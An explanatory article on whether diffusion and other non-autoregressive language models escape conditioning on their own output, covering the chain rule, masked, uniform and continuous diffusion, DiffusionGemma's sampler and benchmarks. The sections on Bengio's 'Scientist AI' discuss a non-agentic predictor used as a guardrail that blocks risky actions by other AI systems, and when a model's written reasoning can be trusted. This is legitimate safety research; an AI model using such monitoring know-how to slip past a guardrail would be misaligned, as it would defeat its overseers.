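# Do diffusion and other non-autoregressive language models escape conditioning on their own output?

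## What does it mean for a language model to condition on its own output?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Calvin University's *Introduction to Generative Modeling* defines it as a probability distribution over these sequences, so every possible document has some probability. In practice, developers train the model on a narrower task. The model reads the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

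A model trained in this way can also generate text if a program picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that generate text like this are called autoregressive (also "causal" or "left-to-right" in lecture slides from Stanford). From the second generated token on, the model's input includes text it produced itself. This is self-conditioning in the broad sense, which means that a model's later computation takes its own earlier output as input.

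Most language models are autoregressive, but not all. Calvin University's *Generative Modeling Introduction* describes diffusion as starting with something complete but noisy and gradually removing the noise. For text, the noise consists of masks (blank placeholders) or random tokens, and the model goes over the whole unfinished stretch several times, often changing many tokens at once. The model doesn't have to write the first word before the second. It is less clear whether it avoids conditioning on its own output, since each pass starts from the text that earlier passes produced.

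### The chain rule and the sampling loop

Autoregressive models rest on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token. The notes for Stanford CS324, a course on language models, write it as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of "the mouse ate the cheese" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "mouse" given "the", times the probability of "ate" given "the mouse", and so on to the end. The rule is exact for any distribution over sequences. What a trained network supplies is an estimate of each factor.

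A toy model that generates three tokens shows where self-conditioning enters. The first token is always "the". The second is "cat" with probability 0.6 or "mouse" with probability 0.4. After "the cat", the third token is "slept" (0.7) or "ate" (0.3); after "the mouse", it is "slept" (0.1) or "ate" (0.9). The chain rule gives "the mouse ate" a probability of 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

When a language model computes the three factors for an existing sentence, such as "the mouse ate", every token in the input comes from outside the model. When it generates text, the input also includes tokens drawn from its own predictions. After "the", the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "mouse", and a random draw picks, say, "cat". The next input is "the cat", which gives "ate" a probability of 0.3. If the draw had picked "mouse", that probability would have been 0.9. Nothing in the input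 marks "cat" as the model's own output, so the network processes it just as if a user had typed it.

Self-conditioning comes from the loop that samples a token and feeds it back, not from the chain rule itself. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from human documents, has no such loop, because the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even where it would have written something else. This creates a training-inference mismatch, in which the model sees human text in training but its own text in use.

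### Asking for a probability instead of a text

The probability that the toy model's third token is "ate" is an average over both possible second words, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. No single run of the sampler uses this average. It uses 0.3 if it drew "cat" and 0.9 if it drew "mouse".

In a one-shot probability query, the model makes one pass over an input that contains none of its own output, and a user reads a probability, such as 0.54, directly from the result. A user can do a version of this with an ordinary language model by putting a yes-or-no question in the prompt and reading the probability of "yes" as the next token, without letting the model write anything.

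Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has built a safety proposal around queries of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) attribute the danger of advanced AI to agents, systems that pursue goals by acting on the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. Bengio launched an organisation for this work, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

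The 2025 Scientist AI design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the observed data, and weights them by simplicity and fit. An inference machine takes a question X, with its context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y by averaging over the theories. One intended use is as a guardrail. Before another AI system carries out an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action does harm, and a program blocks the action if that probability is too high.

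Bengio and colleagues have their system return a probability instead of text, partly because this leaves less room for choice. A prompt has many acceptable continuations, so a system that writes text must settle on one, and a hidden preference could determine which. A probability query has one correct answer given the data and the prior assumptions, and they train the system towards that answer alone. The exception is a question that contradicts itself. It conditions on something with probability zero, which makes every answer equally valid, so they want the system to reject it.

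They also want to assign probabilities to claims rather than to wordings. A language model's probability for a sentence mixes how likely the claim is with how likely anyone is to word it that way. If a system assigns probabilities to claims, multiplying the probability of each claim in a chain of arguments, given the ones before it, gives the probability that the whole chain is true. Language models apply the same chain rule to words, so their product is the probability of a wording.

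The third reason concerns self-conditioning directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, and the Scientist AI has none. Each query goes to a fresh instance, and two identical queries return the same result. They acknowledge that the system can become an agent if someone feeds its outputs and new observations into the next query, and they aim to avoid that loop for non-agentic use.

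The design has since become more complicated. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the stateless system, which they now call the Predictor, but give it two ways to answer. It can return an estimate from the network directly, which they expect to be fast but "potentially incoherent". Or a second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, the Predictor supplies truth values for them, and the system averages its answers over several such draws. A well-trained Predictor should give the same number both ways. The law of total probability demands as much, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out. For an answer Y it reads

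$$P(Y)=\sum_z P(Y\mid z)\,P(z),$$

where z runs over the possible states of whatever the question leaves open. The toy calculation of 0.54 was a case of this, with the second word as z.

With the slower route, the proposal doesn't entirely avoid conditioning on its own output, because the system feeds truth values sampled from the Predictor back into the Predictor as conditions for its next estimate. Unlike in writing, no single sample settles the result, since each one only contributes to an average and is then discarded.

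A system's output can also affect the events it forecasts, even if it answers only in numbers, because people may act on those numbers. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may help cause the run. The 2026 paper therefore requires any forecast q that the system releases to be consistent, meaning that the Predictor must still answer q after accounting for the effect of releasing q. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published figure. Then only q = 0.5 is consistent, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. When a question has several consistent values or none, a separate program uses explicit rules to decide what to release.

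### A pretrained model is also only a predictor

In these respects, the Scientist AI differs less from an ordinary language model than it first seems to. A pretrained model also maps a text to a list of probabilities, with no memory of earlier calls. In ordinary pretraining, its input never includes tokens it generated. It produces text only when someone samples from the list and feeds the sample back in.

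Bengio and colleagues concede much of this. They say a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Goals come in later, when developers train the model to follow instructions or to earn good ratings from people, or when a program around the model writes a goal into the prompt and carries out what the model returns. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) base a safety strategy on treating language models as predictors. The predictor they have in mind chooses each output as the best prediction at that point, without picking early words to make later ones easier to predict. They argue for this picture but also list eight other things that a language model might turn out to be.

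The objection also works in the other direction, because a Scientist AI could be made to write. Bengio and colleagues describe how, to argue that their design loses no ability. Given the beginning of a text, the Predictor can assign a probability to each statement of the form "the next token is X". These are next-token probabilities, so repeatedly sampling a token from them and adding it to the text makes the system an autoregressive model.

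The remaining difference is partly in what the probabilities mean. Given the question "Is the Earth flat?", a language model estimates how a document of this kind continues, and in a flat-earth forum it may well continue with "yes". The Scientist AI's training data would record the forum post as something a named source said, and leave the truth of the claim as an unknown to estimate. This would be a real advantage if it can be achieved, though the 2026 paper gives only requirements for this step of the data processing, not a finished algorithm. The advantage would come from the data and the training objective, so the Predictor would keep it even in a sampling loop, and removing the loop from a language model would not be enough to produce it.

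The objection is right on the narrower matter of self-conditioning. The loop that feeds output back in as input is part of the procedure that runs the network, not the network itself. This is also true of diffusion models. A single pass contains no such loop, so we need to examine the full run, from the first noisy text to the finished one.

### Four tests of escape

"Escape" from self-conditioning can mean at least four things, and a model may manage some of them without the others.

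Under the strictest test, a language model conditions on its own output if any step takes the model's own sample as input. Autoregressive generation does this from the second token on, while a procedure that queries the model only once never does. The test is easy to apply because it requires only a description of the procedure, but it doesn't measure consequences, and a model might condition on its own output at every step without making the text worse.

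A less strict test is whether early choices can be changed later. A model commits to a token when it accepts the token into the unfinished text, so that later steps take it as input. Autoregressive models commit to each token as soon as they sample it, and they can't replace it afterward. Once the toy sampler has drawn "cat", it can't produce the sentence "the mouse ate" in that run. A larger model sometimes adds "sorry, I meant the mouse", but the wrong word stays in the text and in the input. A procedure that can replace earlier tokens would pass this test, even though it conditions on its own samples throughout.

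Another question is whether an early error makes later steps less accurate. Errors can add up even if it does not. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. At 99 per cent per step, its chance of having made no errors falls to one half after about 69 steps, even though it is no more likely to make an error at step 60 than at step 1.

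*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in this part of the study.

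Models generally do worse on longer inputs, so the team had to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were close to perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy fell, and larger size did not prevent this. The models did not write the planted answers, but these should have much the same effect as the models' own, because they appear in the same place and the network has no information about who wrote a token.

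Even in 2025, not every model showed the effect. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models towards getting the task right and away from continuing the pattern, or that the models may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, while prompting them to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter that they read back and raised by one at every step. The counter stayed correct where the running total had failed, although inserted blocks of text could still cause errors.

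Sinha and colleagues use "self-conditioning" in a narrower sense, for this tendency of errors to lead to more errors. In some diffusion models, the same term refers to a feature that feeds the previous step's predictions back into the network as vectors. "Self-conditioning input" is a less ambiguous name for that feature. A diffusion model without it may still condition on its own output in the broad sense, through the tokens it has already filled in.

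The last test is whether the model uses its own words as evidence about who is writing. Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as inferring backwards from an observation to the state of the world that probably produced it. In their example, if we learn that somebody will dig up a buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday. In the same way, a text is evidence about its author.

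Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to the author being careful and 0.2 to the author being careless, and that a careful author would make a certain blunder with probability 0.05 and a careless one with probability 0.4. Once the blunder is in the text, the probability that the author is careless rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds. This update is the same whether a person typed the blunder or the model sampled it by chance. It helps the model produce realistic documents, since real texts do not change authors after every slip, but it is a bad property in a system people want to rely on. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that to trust a model's written step-by-step reasoning, one has to believe the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

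Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, rule out this inference by requiring its Predictor to treat the answers it releases as interventions, meaning changes made to the world from outside. An intervention may change the Predictor's forecast of what happens next, but not its estimates about the past. In the example, if the system had released the blunder itself, the probability that the author is careless would stay at 0.2.

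In practice, the same model can get different results on these tests. The Qwen3 reasoning models were shown answers presented as their own earlier ones, and the errors in those answers did not measurably harm their performance. The Scientist AI's slower route uses its own samples but is not bound by any of them. Conversely, a model might be able to replace any token at any time and still go wrong, because the mistakes already in the text make one another look right.

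## How do masked and diffusion language models write text?

A diffusion language model is trained on human-written passages that a random procedure, called the corruption process, has damaged. The network learns to predict the original tokens. To write something new, a program starts with fully corrupted text and runs the network on it repeatedly, updating the text after each run. Each run and its update make up one denoising step.

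The damage can consist of blanks, wrong words or noisy vectors, and the choice determines what the model reads from the second step on.

### Masked diffusion

In *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov (2026) starts with masked diffusion as the simplest version. The corruption process draws a noise level t between 0 and 1, then independently replaces each token with a mask with probability t. At t = 0.4, "the mouse ate the cheese" loses two of its five tokens on average, and might become "the ___ ate the ___". The network reads the whole corrupted text, including the words after each mask. For each masked position, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

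Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right],$$

where x₀ is the original text, x_t the damaged one and M the set of masked positions. If the network gives "mouse" a probability of 0.2 and "cheese" 0.5, the sum is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30, and dividing by 0.4 gives 5.76. Visible positions add nothing, since the network would only have to copy them. The factor 1/t makes up for the small number of masks in lightly damaged passages. With it, the average loss is an upper bound on −log p(x₀), which an autoregressive model computes exactly through the chain rule. Lowering the loss therefore still pushes the model towards giving human text a high probability.

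To generate text, the sampler starts from a row of masks. At each step the network predicts all the masked tokens, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and discards the rest. The next step's predictions for the remaining masks are conditioned on the kept tokens. A sampler that keeps eight tokens per step fills 256 positions in 32 steps.

After the first of these steps, the model conditions on its own output. Masked models have the same training-inference mismatch as autoregressive ones, because every visible token was correct in training, while at inference some are the model's guesses. In masked models, these guesses are scattered through the text and can influence words to their left. The basic sampler also can't revise a guess. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a word that has replaced a mask as locked in, even if the words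 around it later change. Some newer samplers can remask it.

Mask-Predict, a translation system from 2019, generated text by repeated masking and prediction before this was described as diffusion. It predicted a whole sentence at once, then masked the words to which it had assigned the lowest probability and predicted those again. D3PM (2021) treated masking and random replacement as two cases of one diffusion process. In 2024, SEDD and MDLM introduced better training losses and brought diffusion models close to the performance of autoregressive models about the size of GPT-2. Two larger masked diffusion models followed in 2025, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

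### Uniform diffusion

Uniform diffusion has no masks. Its corruption process replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so "the mouse ate the cheese" might become "the violin ate the seven". With V tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of finding token v at position i is

$$P(x_t^i=v\mid x_0^i)=\kappa_t\,\delta(v,x_0^i)+(1-\kappa_t)\frac{1}{V},$$

where δ is 1 if v is the original token and 0 otherwise, and κ_t falls from 1 for clean text to 0 for pure noise. Nothing in the input marks "violin" as noise. The network has to work out for itself which words don't belong, so the loss covers every position, including the undamaged ones.

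A network trained in this way learns to replace wrong tokens because its training data contains many of them, unlike a masked model's, so it can change any token at any step when generating text. But most of these training errors are easy to spot, because a token drawn at random from a large vocabulary rarely fits its surroundings. The model's own errors tend to be plausible, such as "cat" where "mouse" should be, and the corruption process does not produce errors like these.

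### Continuous diffusion

The third approach works with vectors. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds random noise to those numbers. In a common modern form, the noisy vector is

$$z_t=(1-t)\,e(x)+t\,\varepsilon,$$

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and ε is Gaussian noise. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, gives an example of how the noise can destroy meaning gradually. If similar words have nearby vectors, a little noise makes "cat" indistinguishable from "dog" but leaves it clearly different from "umbrella". The network learns to undo the noise, and only at the end of the run does the program convert the vectors back to tokens, often by picking the nearest one.

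Until then, the model has not fixed any word. A position can lie somewhere between "cat" and "mouse" for most of the run. But each update depends on the current canvas, which after the first step is the result of the model's earlier calculations. Some continuous samplers make a single random draw, for the initial noise, and calculate everything else from it. They never feed a sampled word back in, but they still condition on their own output in the broad sense.

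Diffusion-LM introduced continuous diffusion for text in 2022, but by 2024 nearly all new research had moved to masks and random tokens. Dieleman suspects this was partly because Gulrajani and Hashimoto found in 2023 that their continuous model needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one. Researchers returned to the approach in 2026, mainly, Dieleman thinks, because continuous models are easier to compress into a few steps. In October 2026, *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presented Sigma, the first large continuous model, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma is competitive with masked and autoregressive models on standard mathematics and coding tests.

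The self-conditioning input is now nearly universal in continuous models, and DiffusionGemma, a uniform diffusion model, has adopted it.

### One canvas in DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model that uses about 4 billion of its roughly 25 billion parameters for each token. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag announced it in *DiffusionGemma* (June 2026). Its weights are public and its sampler is short enough to fit on a page, so we can follow exactly what the model takes as input at each step. The account below comes from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026).

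The sampler runs the prompt through the network once and stores the result. It then fills a canvas with 256 random tokens and runs at most 48 denoising steps. At each step, the network takes as input the stored result, the canvas and a set of vectors from its previous predictions. These vectors are all zero at the start. The network outputs a probability distribution over about 262,000 tokens for each of the 256 positions.

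The sampler sharpens these distributions with a temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. The temperature would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 over a full run, but the average canvas takes only about 12 steps, so it usually gets no lower than about 0.7.

Next, the sampler draws a token at every position and has to choose which draws to keep. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. Writing the entropies from lowest to highest as H₁, H₂ and so on, it keeps the first k positions, where k is the largest number for which

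$$H_1+H_2+\dots+H_{k-1}\le 0.1.$$

This budget limits the parallel-sampling error. The sampler draws the kept tokens independently, even though they may depend on one another. One measure of the resulting error is the sum of the tokens' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest single entropy, so the error can't exceed the sum of all the entropies except the largest. That is why the formula stops at k − 1, which also means that the sampler keeps at least one token per step, however uncertain the network is.

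The budget is strict. If the network gives one token a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent at every position, each entropy is 0.056, using natural logarithms, and the sampler keeps two tokens out of 256. If the probabilities are 99.9 and 0.1 per cent, it keeps 13.

All other positions get new random tokens, even those that held accepted tokens in the previous step. DiffusionGemma's sampler redraws the whole canvas at each step, so a token stays only if the network predicts it again and its position again ranks among the most certain.

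The run ends early if the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The sampler then returns those tokens. An average of 0.005 allows a total entropy of 1.28, nearly 13 times the acceptance budget, so the run can end while some positions still hold random tokens. The last pass fills all of these positions at once.

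The stopping rule measures confidence, not correctness. At an earlier stage of training, the model often repeated a token when limited to 48 steps. Repetition is easy to predict, so entropy dropped sharply and the sampler stopped early with bad text. Further training, which combined reinforcement learning with training to use fewer steps, removed most of these failures, but the finished model still occasionally produces strings like "the the the".

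### A sentence in three steps

In this invented example, a model fills a canvas of five tokens to answer a question about what happened to the cheese. The tokens in bold come from the model's own earlier output.

| Step | Canvas that the network reads | Most likely text after this pass | What the sampler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp seven orbit of quickly | the cat ate the cheese | Keeps "the", "cat" and the second "the"; randomises the rest |
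| 2 | **the cat** violin **the** seven | the mouse ate the cheese | Keeps everything except the second word, where "mouse" only narrowly beats "cat" |
| 3 | **the** green **ate the cheese** | the mouse ate the cheese | Finds the same text as before, with high confidence, and stops |

In the first step, the network reads none of its own output. By the third step, four of the five tokens it reads are its own. The fifth, "green", is noise, but the network also receives a vector at that position that carries its previous prediction. If a basic masked sampler had kept "cat" in step 1, it would have had to fit the rest of the sentence to that word.

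The DiffusionGemma Team report an example of such a revision. They asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, which has to write the answer before any of the working, gave −1, then reached −25 in its reasoning and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but it moved to −15 in the next step and then to the correct −25, and it finished after five steps. The team attribute the improvement to the network's ability to read the working that was forming further along the canvas. That working was also the model's own output, so self-conditioning helped to remove the error in this example.

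### From one canvas to the next

A canvas of 256 tokens holds somewhat less than 200 English words. For longer texts, DiffusionGemma finishes one canvas, runs it through the network, adds the result to the stored context and starts again with 256 new random tokens. If h is the prompt and c₁ to c_K are the canvases, the probability of the whole answer splits up as

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_K\mid h)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(c_k\mid h,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}).$$

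This is the chain rule again, applied to canvases instead of tokens. The model can change any word in a canvas until that canvas is finished, after which it can't be changed. If the third canvas contains a wrong calculation, the model can only contradict it or work around it in the fourth.

Most long outputs are largely frozen text. When the model reasoned before answering, its outputs averaged about 4,000 tokens over seven benchmarks, or roughly 16 canvases. On competitive programming problems, they averaged about 11,600 tokens, or 45 canvases. While writing the last of those 45 canvases, the network reads more than 11,000 tokens of its own output that it can no longer change.

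The training-inference mismatch also occurs at this level. In the first phase of training, the earlier canvases are uncorrupted text from the training data, so the model learns to continue correct text. The reinforcement learning phase uses the model's own generated text, which should reduce the mismatch.

Freezing each finished canvas saves computation because the network processes it only once. A model that could revise its entire answer would have to process all of it again at every step. Shorter canvases would make the model more like an autoregressive one, and with a canvas of one token, the chain rule above would be the ordinary token-by-token chain rule.

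### Speed and quality in current systems

Developers build diffusion models mainly for speed. When an autoregressive model serves one user, the processor is largely idle while weights move from memory, which takes most of the time. Processing 256 positions at once uses that idle capacity. One pass of DiffusionGemma takes 3.2 times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4 but yields almost 20 tokens on average. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users, and at around 32 simultaneous requests autoregressive models begin to produce more text in total.

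The DiffusionGemma Team compared several systems on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench v6). LLaDA 2.1 Flash is a much larger successor to LLaDA, Nemotron Diffusion comes from Nvidia, and Mercury 2 is a commercial model from the company Inception. Scores are percentages. Speeds are averages over seven benchmarks and are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed. For example, LLaDA 2.1 Flash ran on eight chips and DiffusionGemma on one.

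| Model | Way of writing | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, same weights | Autoregressive | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 26B, with a drafting method for speed | Autoregressive | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100B | Diffusion | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
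| Nemotron Diffusion, 14B | Diffusion | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | Diffusion | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

The second row is the most informative for our question. DiffusionGemma can still generate text autoregressively, and it scores 15 points higher in mathematics and 2 points higher in programming when it does. The comparison somewhat favors autoregression, because the weights came from an autoregressive model, the later training aimed at very few steps, and the left-to-right answers were longer, which tends to help with reasoning. Still, any gain DiffusionGemma gets from being able to revise a canvas does not make up for its losses elsewhere. Diffusion models need not be weaker, however, since Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming at about twice the speed.

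Inception has released two more models since then. Its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that the September 2026 version generates 1,107 tokens per second. *Mercury 2.5*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports a measured speed of 770 tokens per second and a score of 12 on the tester's intelligence index, against a median of 13 for models in the same price range. Mercury 3 followed on October 19. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second. Inception also reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. The announcement doesn't describe the sampler, so we can't tell from it how freely Mercury 3 can revise what it has written.

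Mercury 3 accepts up to a million tokens of context. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, observes that its speed matters most for agents and coding tools, which call a model many times in a row. In these uses, the output of one call often becomes part of the input to the next, however the model generated it.

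## Is masked denoising just writing in a different order?

Masked diffusion is just writing in a different order if the sampler fills one mask per step. The model then writes one token at a time, like an autoregressive model, but the next token can be anywhere in the sequence. Training it is also equivalent to training an autoregressive model to write in every possible order. The two methods differ when the sampler fills several masks in the same step, which saves time but introduces an error that filling them one at a time avoids.

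### Two descriptions of one loss

The chain rule works in any order. The probability of "the mouse ate" is the probability of "ate" in third place, times the probability of "mouse" in second place given "ate", times the probability of "the" given both. An any-order autoregressive model is a single network that learns to predict the next token under all such orders, with masks in the positions it has not yet reached. For a text of L tokens, its loss is

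$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}}=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{L}-\log p_\theta\big(x^{\sigma(k)}\mid x^{\sigma(1)},\dots,x^{\sigma(k-1)}\big)\right],$$

where σ is a random order and σ(1) is the position that the model fills first. The average runs over all L! orders, which makes 120 for a sentence of five words.

*Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) showed that masked diffusion becomes a model of this kind as its steps become infinitely small. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that the diffusion loss equals the any-order loss. Both losses add up penalties for giving a low probability to a correct token, given some set of visible tokens. For example, one penalty is for giving a low probability to the final word "mouse" when the network sees "the ___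 ate the ___". The two losses are therefore equal if every penalty has the same weight in both.

In the any-order loss, this term appears when a random order fills the three visible positions first and "mouse" next. There are ten ways to choose three positions out of five, so one order in ten starts with these three. The next position filled is equally likely to be "mouse" or "cheese", so the term's weight is 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20.

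In the diffusion loss, this pattern of two masks and three visible words has probability t²(1 − t)³ at noise level t. The loss divides by t and averages over all noise levels between 0 and 1:

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{t}\,t^2(1-t)^3\,dt=\int_0^1 t(1-t)^3\,dt=\frac{1}{20}.$$

The weights match for this term and for every other. With m masks in a text of L tokens, the integral is (m − 1)!(L − m)!/L!. This equals 1/m divided by the number of ways to place the m masks, which is also the weight in the any-order count.

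The equivalence also explains why the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on −log p(x₀). If a model picks an order at random and then writes, the probability of a text is the average of its probabilities under the different orders. The loss averages the negative logarithms instead, and that average is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the average probability. The two are equal when all orders give the text the same probability.

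*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar equivalence for sampling. In continuous time, each mask disappears at its own random moment, so no two disappear together, and each remaining mask is equally likely to be next. The order does not depend on the network, which affects only the token that replaces each mask. Exact sampling therefore means repeatedly picking a masked position at random, running the network and drawing a token for that position. A sampler that does this ran up to 20 times faster than one that simulated the process in many small time steps, most of which change nothing. The network also does not need the noise level t as an input, because the right token for a mask depends only on the visible tokens.

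From this point of view, a sampler that fills eight masks in one step makes eight draws but runs the network only before the first. The other seven use predictions that don't account for the tokens drawn earlier in the step.

Learning to predict words in every order is harder than learning one order. For a five-word sentence, a left-to-right model has to learn 5 predictions, one for each word. An any-order model has to learn 80, because it may have to predict each word from any of the 16 combinations of the other four. On text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Hoogeboom and colleagues found that their any-order model needed 1.43 bits per character, while a model that learned only one order needed 1.35. Zheng and colleagues measured the perplexity of generated texts under another language model, which is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability. Masked models scored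 around 100, and an autoregressive model of the same design scored below 40. Earlier work had reported that masked models did better on this measure, but Zheng's team found that rounding errors had made the samplers favour likely tokens.

Those were small models that filled masks in a random order. LLaDA and Dream usually first fill the positions where the network is most certain. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on LLaDA that this works better than a random order. A perfect model would work equally well in either order, because all its probabilities would be equally accurate.

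### What the equivalence leaves out

The counting argument depends on the fact that masked diffusion training hides some of the original text's tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Each masked passage therefore looks like a text that has been partly written in some order.

Uniform diffusion can't be described as writing in a different order. An intermediate text such as "the violin ate the seven" does not correspond to a stage in any order, and the model can change the same position several times in one run. Ou and colleagues note that their method does not carry over directly to uniform diffusion. Continuous diffusion fits the description even less, since it has no tokens to order until the end of the run.

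A masked model, too, is no longer equivalent to any-order autoregression if its sampler remasks tokens. The training loss is still the any-order loss, but generation no longer follows a single order because the sampler fills some positions more than once. Models that write canvas by canvas can also vary the order only within a canvas.

### Why feeding samples back does no harm by itself

If a network gives the exact conditional probability of any token given any others, the order in which it writes does not change how likely it is to produce a given text. In the toy example with the cat and the mouse, writing from left to right gives "the mouse ate" a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A sampler that fills the third position first draws "ate" with probability 0.54, the average from the one-shot probability query. Given "ate", the second word is "mouse" with probability 0.36 / 0.54, or two thirds.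 The product is 0.54 × 2/3 = 0.36 again.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues prove this for a much larger class of samplers, including those that choose the next position based on the tokens already filled in. Whatever order the positions are filled in, the conditional probabilities multiply to the true probability of the finished text. The sampler's choices of position only divide that probability among the possible orders, so summing over the orders recovers it.

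This holds only if the sampler chooses each position before it draws the token. If it draws tokens for all positions and then keeps the high-probability draws, it will write common words too often.

Feeding samples back therefore adds no distortion of its own. A network that returns probabilities for single tokens does not directly give the joint distribution, the probabilities of whole texts. A program can sample from the joint distribution by drawing a token, adding it to the input and running the network again. Such a sampler fails the strictest test of escape because it conditions on its own output from the second step on, but it still produces texts with exactly the right probabilities.

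An exact sampler that draws "cat" and can't take it back is still sampling correctly. In the toy example, 60% of texts should contain "cat", and once the word is there, the sampler draws the remaining words with the right probabilities. The ability to revise therefore helps only if something other than that commitment has gone wrong.

Many samplers deliberately sharpen the network's probabilities or simply take the most likely token. The order then matters even if the network is perfect. In the toy example, taking the most likely word from left to right gives "the cat slept". Starting from the third word gives "the mouse ate", because "ate" is more likely than "slept" (0.54 against 0.46), and "mouse" is more likely than "cat" once "ate" is in place. Ben-Hamu and colleagues took the most likely token in all their experiments, and DiffusionGemma lowers its temperature during the run. Their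 outputs are therefore not fair draws from the joint distribution, but sharpening would have the same effect in an autoregressive model.

### Two cities in one step

Suppose a two-token text is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with probability 0.5 each. The canvas starts with two masks. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each for the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each for the second. These are the correct marginal distributions, the probabilities of tokens at each position considered separately.

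If the sampler draws both tokens in the same step, the draws are independent, so all four combinations are equally likely and half of them are nonsense.

| Text | True probability | Both tokens in one step | One token per step, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

We usually measure such an error by taking the ratio of the true probability to the sampler's probability and averaging its logarithm over the true texts. For both real cities the ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so the error is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. We get the same number by adding the entropies of the two tokens, 1 bit each, and subtracting the entropy of the pair, which is also 1 bit.

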